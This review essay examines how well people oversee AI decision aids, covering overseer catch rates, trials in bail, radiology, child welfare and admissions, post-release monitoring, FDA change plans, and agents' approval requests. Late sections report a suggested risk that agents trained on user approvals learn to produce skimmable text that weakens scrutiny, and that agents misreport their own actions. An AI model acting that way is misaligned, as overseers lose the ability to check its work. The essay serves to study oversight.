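To improve on a system that is right 90% of the time, an overseer must overturn wrong recommendations at more than nine times the rate of right ones. In the example, the ratio is six. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the ratio must exceed 99, so an overseer who improves a mediocre system may well make its better successor worse.

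The two rates also don't show whether an overseer recognised an error or just happened to have a different opinion. Most researchers therefore ask people to answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this. Suppose the overseer's first answer is right on 15 of the 20 cases where the system is wrong and on 144 of the 180 where the system is right. That makes 159 right answers out of 200, or about 80%, and 51 disagreements with the system.

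- In the 15 disagreements where the overseer was right, they kept their answer 12 times. Their relative self-reliance is 80%.
- In the 36 where the system was right, they switched to its answer 18 times. Their relative AI reliance is 50%.

We can now see that the overseer's bigger problem is sticking with their own mistakes. When they are wrong and the system then gives them the right answer, they keep their own answer half the time, so a warning about automation bias would be the wrong training for them. A drawback of having people answer before they see the system's answer is that it changes the job. If radiologists on the ward see the software's marks as soon as they open the scan, a study that hides the marks at first has tested a different way of working.

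Finally, a study needs to compare the pair with both the person alone and the system alone. The pair's 87% is higher than the overseer's 80% but lower than the system's 90%. Researchers who made only the first comparison would call this a success. Sánchez (2026) describes a randomised trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%.

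### Randomised advice and planted errors

If doctors choose when to consult a system, they may consult it mainly on hard cases, and comparing assisted with unassisted decisions will then make the system look harmful. Researchers avoid this by randomly choosing which cases, or which people, get the advice.

Tests of the person and the system together also need many cases. Only the overturned recommendations count in the comparison with the system alone, because the other decisions are identical. The overseer in the example overturned 30, improving 12 decisions and worsening 18. Thirty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time, so 200 cases aren't enough to conclude that this overseer does harm. With 2,000 cases and the same proportions, a split that uneven would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

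The catch rate is harder still to measure. Catching 12 of 20 errors is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. To measure a rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital would need about 92 errors. A system that errs on 2% of cases would produce that many in about 4,600 cases.

Researchers therefore plant errors, either by altering the system's outputs or by selecting cases it gets wrong. This is efficient, but people who meet an error in every third case will probably look harder than people who meet one a month. An invented error may also be easier to spot than a natural one. If a hospital plants errors in live work, someone has to withdraw each one before it affects a patient.

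Who takes part in these studies also matters. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 studies of paid online workers and found that 41 mentioned a base payment but no bonus. If those reports are complete, workers in those 41 studies earned nothing extra for spotting an error, whereas a nurse or a judge has reasons besides pay to catch one.

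### When the decision hides the outcome

All these measures require that somebody eventually learns the right answer. Often the decision prevents this. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure the effect of advice in such cases and applies it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin.

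A judge there either releases an arrested person on a signature or requires cash bail. The judge can err by releasing someone on a signature who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who wouldn't have offended, but the court sees only the first kind of error. Suppose the judge sees an algorithm's recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and doesn't see one in another 1,000 (these figures are invented).

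| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, then offended | 150 | 135 |
| Released on a signature, did not offend | 600 | 605 |
| Cash bail required | 250 | 260 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group contains roughly the same number of people, *G*, who would not offend if released on a signature. The judge needlessly required bail from *G* − 600 people without advice and from *G* − 605 with it. We don't know *G*, so we can't calculate the total number of errors in either group, but *G* cancels out when we subtract one total from the other. Advice prevented 5 needless bail decisions and 15 releases that ended in an offence, so the judge made 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with advice.

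This works only if the advice affects the outcome through the judge's decision alone, so the arrested person mustn't know whether the judge saw it. Advice in one case also mustn't influence the judge's decisions in later cases.

The system alone is harder to assess, because no group of people had their bail decided by the algorithm. When the algorithm would have released someone but the judge required bail, the outcome of releasing that person is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore calculate only a range for the difference between the algorithm and the judge. The range narrows as the two agree more often. They can calculate it for any system whose answers they can compute afterwards, including one that was not used in the trial.

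The interim data from the real trial covered 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision differed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation and 25% of cases where the judge did. Seeing it therefore had some influence on decisions, but it made no significant difference to the error rate, whether an error meant misjudging who would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The algorithm alone would have required bail needlessly much more often than the judge did.

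### Why a single session can mislead

As people get used to a system, they may stop checking it, start ignoring its alerts or learn where it goes wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. It proposes measuring four effects. To illustrate them, suppose doctors' accuracy in week 20 depends on their history with the system as follows.

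| Doctors in week 20 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Have never had advice | 80% |
| Get advice for the first time | 86% |
| Get advice, as in every earlier week | 83% |
| Lose the advice they had in every earlier week | 76% |

The immediate effect of advice is 86 − 80 = +6 points. The habituation effect, the change that comes from getting used to the advice, is 83 − 86 = −3. Their sum is the global effect, +3, which is what a hospital would gain by adopting the system. The skilling effect, the loss of accuracy when the system is suddenly unavailable, is 76 − 80 = −4. A one-session study measures only the immediate effect, so its estimate here would be twice the real benefit.

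Randomising case by case can instead overstate the system's benefit. If every doctor gets advice on a random half of their cases for 20 weeks, their unassisted cases no longer show how they would have done without the system. If half exposure were enough to produce the full effects in the table, the trial would compare 83% with 76% and show a gain of 7 points, when the true gain is 3.

Wang and Baiocchi's remedy is to randomise people instead of cases. Some people always have advice, some never do, some start receiving it at staggered dates, and some lose it at staggered dates. Researchers can then estimate all four effects without that bias, but less precisely than a simpler trial with the same number of people would estimate the global effect alone.

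The bail trial randomised by case, so advice in one case could have influenced the judge in later ones. An earlier analysis of the trial tested for this and found no evidence of it, but the researchers acknowledged that their test might have been too weak.

### Do people and systems do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a larger analysis of generative AI, in which AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

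| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results compared with the person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effect | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Results compared with the better of the two | 370 | 171 |
| Effect | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

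Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a measurement of the AI alone. The other 91% could not have shown the problem in the opening example, where the overseer improves with the system's help but still makes the system's answers worse.

The averages combine two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, when people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with an effect of +0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues with AI advice on hotel reviews and birds, which was part of the analysis, had both results. On fake reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On birds, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.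 The ratio *a* / (1 − *a*) gives a further reason, since a more accurate system leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly override.

As systems improve, more jobs will fall into the second group. An organisation that adds a human reviewer to a system more accurate than its staff should expect average accuracy to fall unless its own tests show otherwise. It may still want the reviewer for accountability or to prevent rare disasters, but it should then test whether the reviewer prevents them.

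These averages can't predict the result in a particular workplace, because the experiments varied widely. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI advised and a person made the final decision, so the losses don't necessarily apply to other arrangements. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task, though those studies may have differed in other ways too.

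### What people do with wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, one of the main studies in Sánchez's review, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%.

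Part of this large fall may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment didn't measure how well people read without one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study of brain scans, had nine readers assess 20 cases with and without AI. On cases where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Both studies suggest that experience protects people to some degree, though in the mammogram study even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

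Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20).

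If the errors harmed performance only on the three altered cases, the adjusted gap on those cases was about 28 points. The comparison group received correct advice on them, so this gap again combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to measure the two effects separately. The trial shows that trained physicians can still make mistakes, but it cannot show whether the course helped because every participant had taken it.

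The most encouraging evidence comes from real work at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 for risk. For some high scores, screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so screeners had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones.

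Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Among reports labelled for mandatory investigation, they investigated 66% overall, but 57% of those that shouldn't have had the label. So they overrode the tool more often when its score was wrong, even when this meant asking a supervisor. For scores that were too high, however, this pattern was clear only in the highest-scoring group.

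The screeners paid some attention to the tool. After it arrived, the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But they also had the call itself and the county's records, where the correct data were still available. Anyone who gives those sources some weight will depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one, even without noticing that the score is faulty. That is still useful oversight, and it is a reason to keep the original evidence in front of the overseer. The screeners had learned to do the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people trained with the tool from the start would do as well.

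The study counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model would have calculated with the right inputs, so it doesn't show whether screeners caught the cases where the model itself was mistaken. Outcomes give this definition some support. Caseworkers opened a case after more than half the investigations in which a displayed score of 11 to 15 had been too low, compared with 15% for other scores in that range. Nobody knows what caseworkers would have found if they had investigated the reports that screeners turned away.

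### The college admissions experiment

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. A selective university ranks applicants by merit, but it also tries to put together a class that meets several goals. Lee and colleagues therefore asked instead whether the decision about an applicant depends on which of two equally defensible scores the admissions officer sees.

The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic and was getting more applications, so it wanted a score to help officers allocate their attention. The scores came from Lee and colleagues' two models, one trained on the 2020–21 admissions cycle and the other on that cycle and the one before. The models had similar AUCs (0.81 and 0.82) but gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The difference was usually a point or two on the ten-point scale and occurred most often near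 its middle.

For each application, officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it came from. Neither model was known to be worse, so the design avoided the ethical problem of deliberately lowering some applicants' scores. When the models disagreed, the random choice also determined whether the officer saw the higher or the lower score.

The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when the officer saw the higher score and 4.0% when the officer saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to +1.1. The difference was similarly small for women, first-generation students, applicants from under-represented minorities, and applicants who scored 9 or 10 on at least one model.

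Larger disagreements between the models didn't consistently produce larger effects. When the first model scored an applicant three points higher than the second, the university admitted 5.3% of those shown with the higher score and 1.6% of those shown with the lower. (The paper prints this difference with a minus sign, but its admission rates make the difference positive.) When the second model scored an applicant five points higher, the university admitted none of those shown with the higher score and 4.7% of those shown with the lower. This reversal looks more like chance in small groups than a pattern in how officers think.

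The effect is small in absolute terms, but the base chance of admission is only 4.0%. The experiment can't rule out an increase of 1.1 percentage points, which would improve an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. It does rule out officers simply following the score, or anything close to that.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between two explanations for this result. Officers may have understood that a 6 and a 7 mean much the same and given the score a sensible weight alongside essays and recommendation letters, or they may hardly have looked at it. Admission rates rose steeply with the displayed score, but the models predict whom the university tends to admit, so rates would rise with the score even if officers never saw it.

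A follow-up could distinguish between the two explanations without affecting real applicants. Officers could reread old applications with some scores changed drastically, such as from 9 to 2. Officers whose decisions still didn't change would be disregarding the score, while those who reacted only to drastic changes would be using it with discretion. In the original experiment, only about 4% of the disagreements were of five or six points, too few to tell which explanation is right.

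Until someone runs such a test, the experiment shows only that the accidental choice between two models had little influence on who got in at that office, where the officers were experienced and the score was presented as a rough guide. It doesn't show that the officers would catch a bad score, since the choice of model would also have had no influence on an officer who never looked at the scores. In a hospital, ignoring the software's output would protect patients from its errors, but they would also lose the benefit when it was right.

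### Few of these studies varied what people knew

Most of these studies varied whether people had advice or whether it was right, not what they knew about its reliability. Eight individual studies in this body of evidence, including Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, bear directly on how clinicians, judges, screeners, officers and volunteers perform with advice. One of the eight varied information from validation, and none varied information about verification. A further set of experiments, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), varied information about uncertainty.

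Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of them. Each group of 20 saw something different.

| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
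| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer and the AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Showing probabilities didn't improve accuracy. On visual puzzles, another 100 participants did slightly better with probabilities than with the answer alone, but the difference could be chance. The AI's explanations worked best on the legal questions, but people who saw them on the puzzles corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group. Developers therefore can't assume a display that helps with one task will help with another.

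Only the group with the AI's explanations was more accurate than the AI alone (60%), and the AI's low accuracy made this easier. If people accepted right answers and corrected wrong ones at the same rates with a system that was right 98% of the time, their accuracy would be 0.98 × 89.2% + 0.02 × 47.5% = 88%, ten points worse than the system alone. They would presumably accept more of its answers as they learned how good it was, but then they might also catch fewer errors.

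The 2024 meta-analysis also found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, but it was comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. Experiments that directly tested confidence scores or prediction sets have had mixed results, and hardly any took place in workplaces.

### Can oversight make a flawed tool look safe?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green examined 41 policy documents on human involvement in automated decisions and published a critique of such policies in 2022. According to Sterz and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, he argues that these policies let governments use a risky tool if a person oversees it, although there is little evidence that people can do this reliably. This requirement then makes the tool look acceptable while its faults remain. Organisations often buy such a system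 because they think human judgement is unreliable, yet they then appoint a human to correct it.

The evidence on wrong advice supports much of this. Given the results of the trial in Pakistan, a hospital's promise that a trained physician will review every output of a diagnostic tool should give patients little reassurance. But oversight can work, since the child welfare screeners show that people can reduce the damage from a real fault.

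The best reply to Green is that institutions can be required to show that their oversight works before they rely on it. Green proposes something similar, asking for evidence that people can oversee a system before a policy requires them to. A hospital could be made to publish how many of the system's errors its staff catch and how many correct outputs they overturn, along with the accuracy of the system alone and of the staff alone. It would set the pass mark in advance and repeat the test after some months of use. Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors or require anyone to measure that rate.

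Under such a rule, an institution that chose the planted errors itself would be tempted to choose easy ones, so an outside body should select them, preferably from errors the system has made elsewhere. If the staff fail the test, the institution should have to change the tool, the job or its decision to use the tool, not just retrain the staff.

Even a good result would not answer one part of the critique, because a test of oversight counts errors against a standard that may itself be flawed. The admissions models predicted whom the university would have admitted in the past. If those past decisions were unfair to some applicants, officers could correct every departure from them and earn a perfect score for oversight while preserving the unfairness.

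## Monitoring after release and renewing the validation

A joint test of the staff and the software applies only to the patients, software version and working habits it covered. All of these change after release, so somebody has to keep checking the results and decide when to validate again.

### Why a validation result expires

The patients may change, for instance when a nearby clinic closes and its older patients start coming to the hospital. The supplier may retrain the model, or the hospital may buy a new scanner. People may also check less carefully after seeing the software get a few hundred cases right.

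The system's decisions can also change the outcomes, as when early treatment makes a correct sepsis warning look false. The danger grows if the developer retrains the software on records of these outcomes. Suppose the software gives 100 patients a 40% chance of sepsis, and 40 of them would develop it without early treatment. Doctors act on the warnings and prevent 30 of those cases, so the records show only 10. After retraining, the software will give similar patients a 10% chance, doctors may stop treating them early, and up to 40 in 100 will then develop sepsis. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who got early treatment and have clinicians judge whether those patients were already showing signs of infection.

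### What to check after release

Input checks give the earliest warning because they don't require outcomes. Each day, a program compares new cases with the validation data on features such as patients' ages, missing values and scanner type. If 12% of the validation patients were over 80 and 30% of this month's are, someone should check how well the software works for that group. A change in the inputs doesn't always cause more errors, and errors can rise while the inputs look normal, for example when a new strain of a disease makes the same symptoms more dangerous.

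Calibration can be checked only once outcomes are known. If the software gave each of 400 patients a 15% chance of a disease, about 60 of them should have it, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 88 would be a clear sign of miscalibration.

Many outcomes become known late, and the early ones can mislead. When the software flags a possible cancer, a biopsy can confirm it or rule it out within weeks, but a cancer that the software missed may not be found for two years. A hospital that counts only the results it has after three months will see most of the false alarms and few of the misses. It should therefore compare groups of patients after the same length of follow-up.

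The number of overrides is available immediately but hard to interpret. More overrides could mean that the software has got worse, that the cases are harder or that new staff are more sceptical. Fewer could mean that the software has improved or that people have stopped checking. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest tracking review times as well. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. They warn that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data to rate employees, and that a measure loses its value once people work to satisfy it.

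### Why one overseer seldom notices a decline

Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cases with known outcomes that it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645 · √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 · √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.04)]² ≈ 190.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 190 cases, the hospital should expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and it would raise the alarm at 13. (Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact chance of detection with this rule is nearer 76%.)

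If a radiologist reads 40 scans a week with the software and later learns the true diagnosis for one in ten, that gives four confirmed results a week. Collecting 190 would take 47 weeks. After ten weeks, the radiologist would expect 1.6 errors at the old rate and 3.2 at the new one. Even at the new rate, there is a 37% chance of seeing two or fewer errors. It is therefore unsurprising that most physicians in the heart-sound experiment missed a much steeper decline.

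A department with 25 such radiologists gets 100 confirmed results a week and would have 190 in about two weeks. If the diagnoses take three months to arrive, the department can meanwhile track how often the radiologists and the software disagree, as long as radiologists record their own reading before they see the software's. Suppose the radiologists are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the software's. The rise in errors would increase disagreements only from 22.4% to 24.8%, and detecting that takes about 1,900 cases. The department reads 1,000 scans a week, so it would have enough in two weeks without waiting for the diagnoses. It would still have to find out whether the software or the radiologists had got worse.

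Pooling data across sites can also hide a fault at one of them. If the error rate doubles at only one of 20 equally busy hospitals, the pooled rate rises from 4% to 4.2%. Detecting a rise that small takes about 60,000 cases, or 3,000 from each hospital, while 190 cases from the affected hospital would have been enough to detect the doubling there. A developer should therefore monitor each site and important patient group separately, as well as the pooled rate.

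### Setting the alarm and deciding who can stop the system

A hospital that runs a fresh test every month with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. One alternative is a running total called a CUSUM. To detect a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8%, each error adds ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.69 to the total and each right answer subtracts 0.043, but the total never goes below zero. The total tends to fall back towards zero when the error rate is 4%, but at 8% it climbs by about 0.016 per case on average until it reaches the alarm level. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a real rise.

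The hospital should decide beforehand what happens at each level. After a small rise, staff might review recent errors. After a larger one, they might suspend the software until they find the cause. Where a single error could kill someone, it may be right to suspend the software first and investigate afterwards.

Gaube and colleagues list several interventions, from correcting one output to halting a process, escalating a decision or retraining the system. These require different powers. A radiologist can ignore the software for one patient. A clinical safety officer should be able to suspend it for the whole department without first persuading the manager who bought it, and the developer should be able to withdraw a faulty version everywhere. The hospital also needs enough staff who can do the work without the software, or staff will be afraid to switch it off.

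### Which updates need a new validation

After an update, a regression test runs the new version on stored cases and compares its outputs with the old version's, case by case. This test is enough for some changes but not others.

| Change | Minimum check |
|---|---|
| New screen layout, same model | Regression test showing identical outputs, and a short trial with users |
| New alert threshold | Recalculated misses and false alarms on recent local cases, and a check on workload |
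| Retrained model, same use | New held-out test with subgroup results, then silent running |
| New scanner or patient group | Validation on cases from that scanner or group |
| New intended use, or fewer human approvals | Full revalidation, including a test of people and system together |

An updated model can make fewer errors overall but fail on cases that the old version got right. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 stored cases wrong, and the new one corrects 30 of those but makes 20 new mistakes. The new version gets 40 wrong in total, but half of those are cases where overseers had learned to trust the system. The developer should tell overseers which kinds of cases the system now handles less reliably. Developers also need to replace the stored cases once they have used them to adjust the model.

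### How the FDA handles changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission when a change to a medical device affects its intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. AI software that developers often retrain could therefore need many reviews. A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one.

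In its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In the 2024 edition, FDA says the method should include acceptance criteria set in advance. It also recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, and illustrates the limits with hypothetical examples.

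| Authorised change | What the manufacturer does | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms | Follows the plan, and the alarm meets its targets | No |
| The same | Finds that the new model can also predict instability before it starts, and wants to claim this | Yes |
| Run skin-lesion software on more smartphones | Adds two phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | No |
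| The same | Switches to a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Retrain ventilator software for one group of patients | Measures success against a different reference from the one in the plan | Yes |

The intensive-care plan requires fewer false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the original caught 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 points, the manufacturer has to show that the new version catches more than 87%. A version that catches 268 of 300 emergencies (89.3%) fails, because the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 86.4%. A version that catches 1,072 of 1,200 has the same percentage but passes, because the larger sample raises the lower limit to 87.9%. Comparing each version with the original also prevents a slow decline. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, ten updates could each lose one point and pass,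 reducing sensitivity to 80%.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks legal action. The FDA also recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs. Its questions for manufacturers include how they will detect a decline in performance for particular groups of patients, how they will track misdiagnoses that don't count as adverse events, and whether they can return devices to an earlier version. The guidance doesn't set an error rate at which a manufacturer must act.

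Generative AI, such as language models, doesn't fit this scheme as easily. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), current rules call for verification after release when the design changes, but these devices may drift even without a distinct update. The FDA's paper suggests periodic benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs and monitoring for declining performance. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says it has been reluctant to do in practice. Monitoring may have to include the underlying general-purpose model, as the law firm Katten points out, and another company may control that model. The FDA published these proposals for comment, and some might require new legal powers.

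### Do AI agents wear down their overseers?

Agents are harder to monitor because they take many actions and their suppliers update them often. Suppose a company learns the outcomes of 50 agent tasks a week and the supplier releases a new version every two weeks. Each version is replaced after about 100 known outcomes, fewer than the 190 needed to detect a doubling of the error rate from 4% to 8%. The company can combine results from different versions only if it assumes they are equally reliable. It would do better to keep each version for longer and try each new one on a small share of tasks first.

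Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent designs also make people worse at overseeing agents. In their account, agents ask for so many approvals that people stop reading the requests closely. Because the agents do the underlying work, people get less practice at it and lose track of what is going on, which leaves them least prepared for the rare failures when they are most needed. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

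Mitchell and colleagues raise a further possible risk, which they don't measure. If developers train the next version of an agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a smooth summary rewards the agent for writing text that is easy to skim. The next version may then give people even less reason to look closely.

The evidence cited for skill loss includes a 2025 observational study of endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The evidence on attention includes developers who admit to losing concentration, and interviews in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These findings make it plausible that people who oversee agents lose skill and attention, but don't establish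 it. An observational study can't rule out other causes, and writing an essay is a different task from checking an agent's work. Stronger evidence would come from following the same overseers for months and measuring how many planted errors they caught.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because people seldom study them and they can be wrong.

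Proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors; anyone who misses a planted error rests or is retrained. Practice without AI seems worthwhile wherever staff would have to take over if the system stopped.

### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied oversight as part of an ordinary job. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant, alongside their teaching and marking. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, so most went unread.

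The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". Their main complaint after six weeks was that they couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The comments mostly had none, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before using them. The researchers used them to revise the assistant's instructions only once, in week nine.

That week they also added five features to the software. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new version, and the study didn't measure how many of the assistant's errors they found.

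Tutors also disagreed about what counted as an error. One tutor noticed that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can settle this, and that the teaching team or the supplier has to decide how the assistant should behave. Monitoring also requires this decision, because nobody can measure an error rate without a definition of an error.

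Eight tutors on one course are too few to show how common these problems are. But in earlier workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025) gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which allowed about 15 seconds each, and found this frustrating and ineffective.

### What an approval request should contain

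If an agent requests approval 200 times a day and its overseer has one hour to review the requests, each gets 18 seconds. If only ten of those actions could do serious harm, and software limits what the agent can do in the others, the overseer can review just the ten and spend six minutes on each. The designer's first task is therefore to decide which actions need a person's approval.

For those that do, Mitchell and colleagues recommend requiring explicit verification, grouping related actions into one list of changes, offering alternatives and having software check whatever doesn't need judgement. Here is an invented example of a request from an agent that manages a hospital's X-ray appointments.

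| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Move 46 appointments from Tuesday to Thursday and text the patients |
| Reason | Scanner service on Tuesday, with a link to the engineer's notice |
| Changes | Old and new times for every patient, with three urgent cases at the top |
| Can it be undone? | Appointments yes, text messages no |
| Checks | No double bookings. Nobody has checked whether patients can travel on Thursday |
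| Track record | Staff corrected 4 of the last 100 such requests, but the agent changed version three days ago |
| Alternatives | Send the three urgent patients to the other scanner, or postpone the service |

Ordinary software should compile the list of changes from the booking system, because an agent's account of its own actions can be wrong. The entry on travel gives the overseer something specific to find out. For the riskiest actions, the overseer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's proposal. Since this technique didn't help the physicians in the heart-sound study, a company should test the whole request with planted errors before relying on it.

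### Oversight that belongs to the organisation

One overseer can't tell from even a perfect approval request that errors have doubled across 20 hospitals. Nor can the request give them more time, define what counts as an error or stop a manager from rewarding speed. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships between the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. For example, a precise-looking risk score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks argues for this effect rather than measuring it, but the tutors clearly wanted such exchanges, because they were already sharing puzzling conversations privately before they had a page for it.

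The organisation is therefore responsible for pooling outcomes, testing updates, protecting time for review and keeping staff in practice. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody should oversee a system if they benefit from having its outputs approved.

When several people share these duties, the radiologist may assume that the safety officer is watching the error rate, while the safety officer assumes that the developer is. Each duty needs a named person with the data and authority to carry it out. Doctors read a label before using the software, and the hospital could print on it the name and telephone number of the person who can suspend the software.
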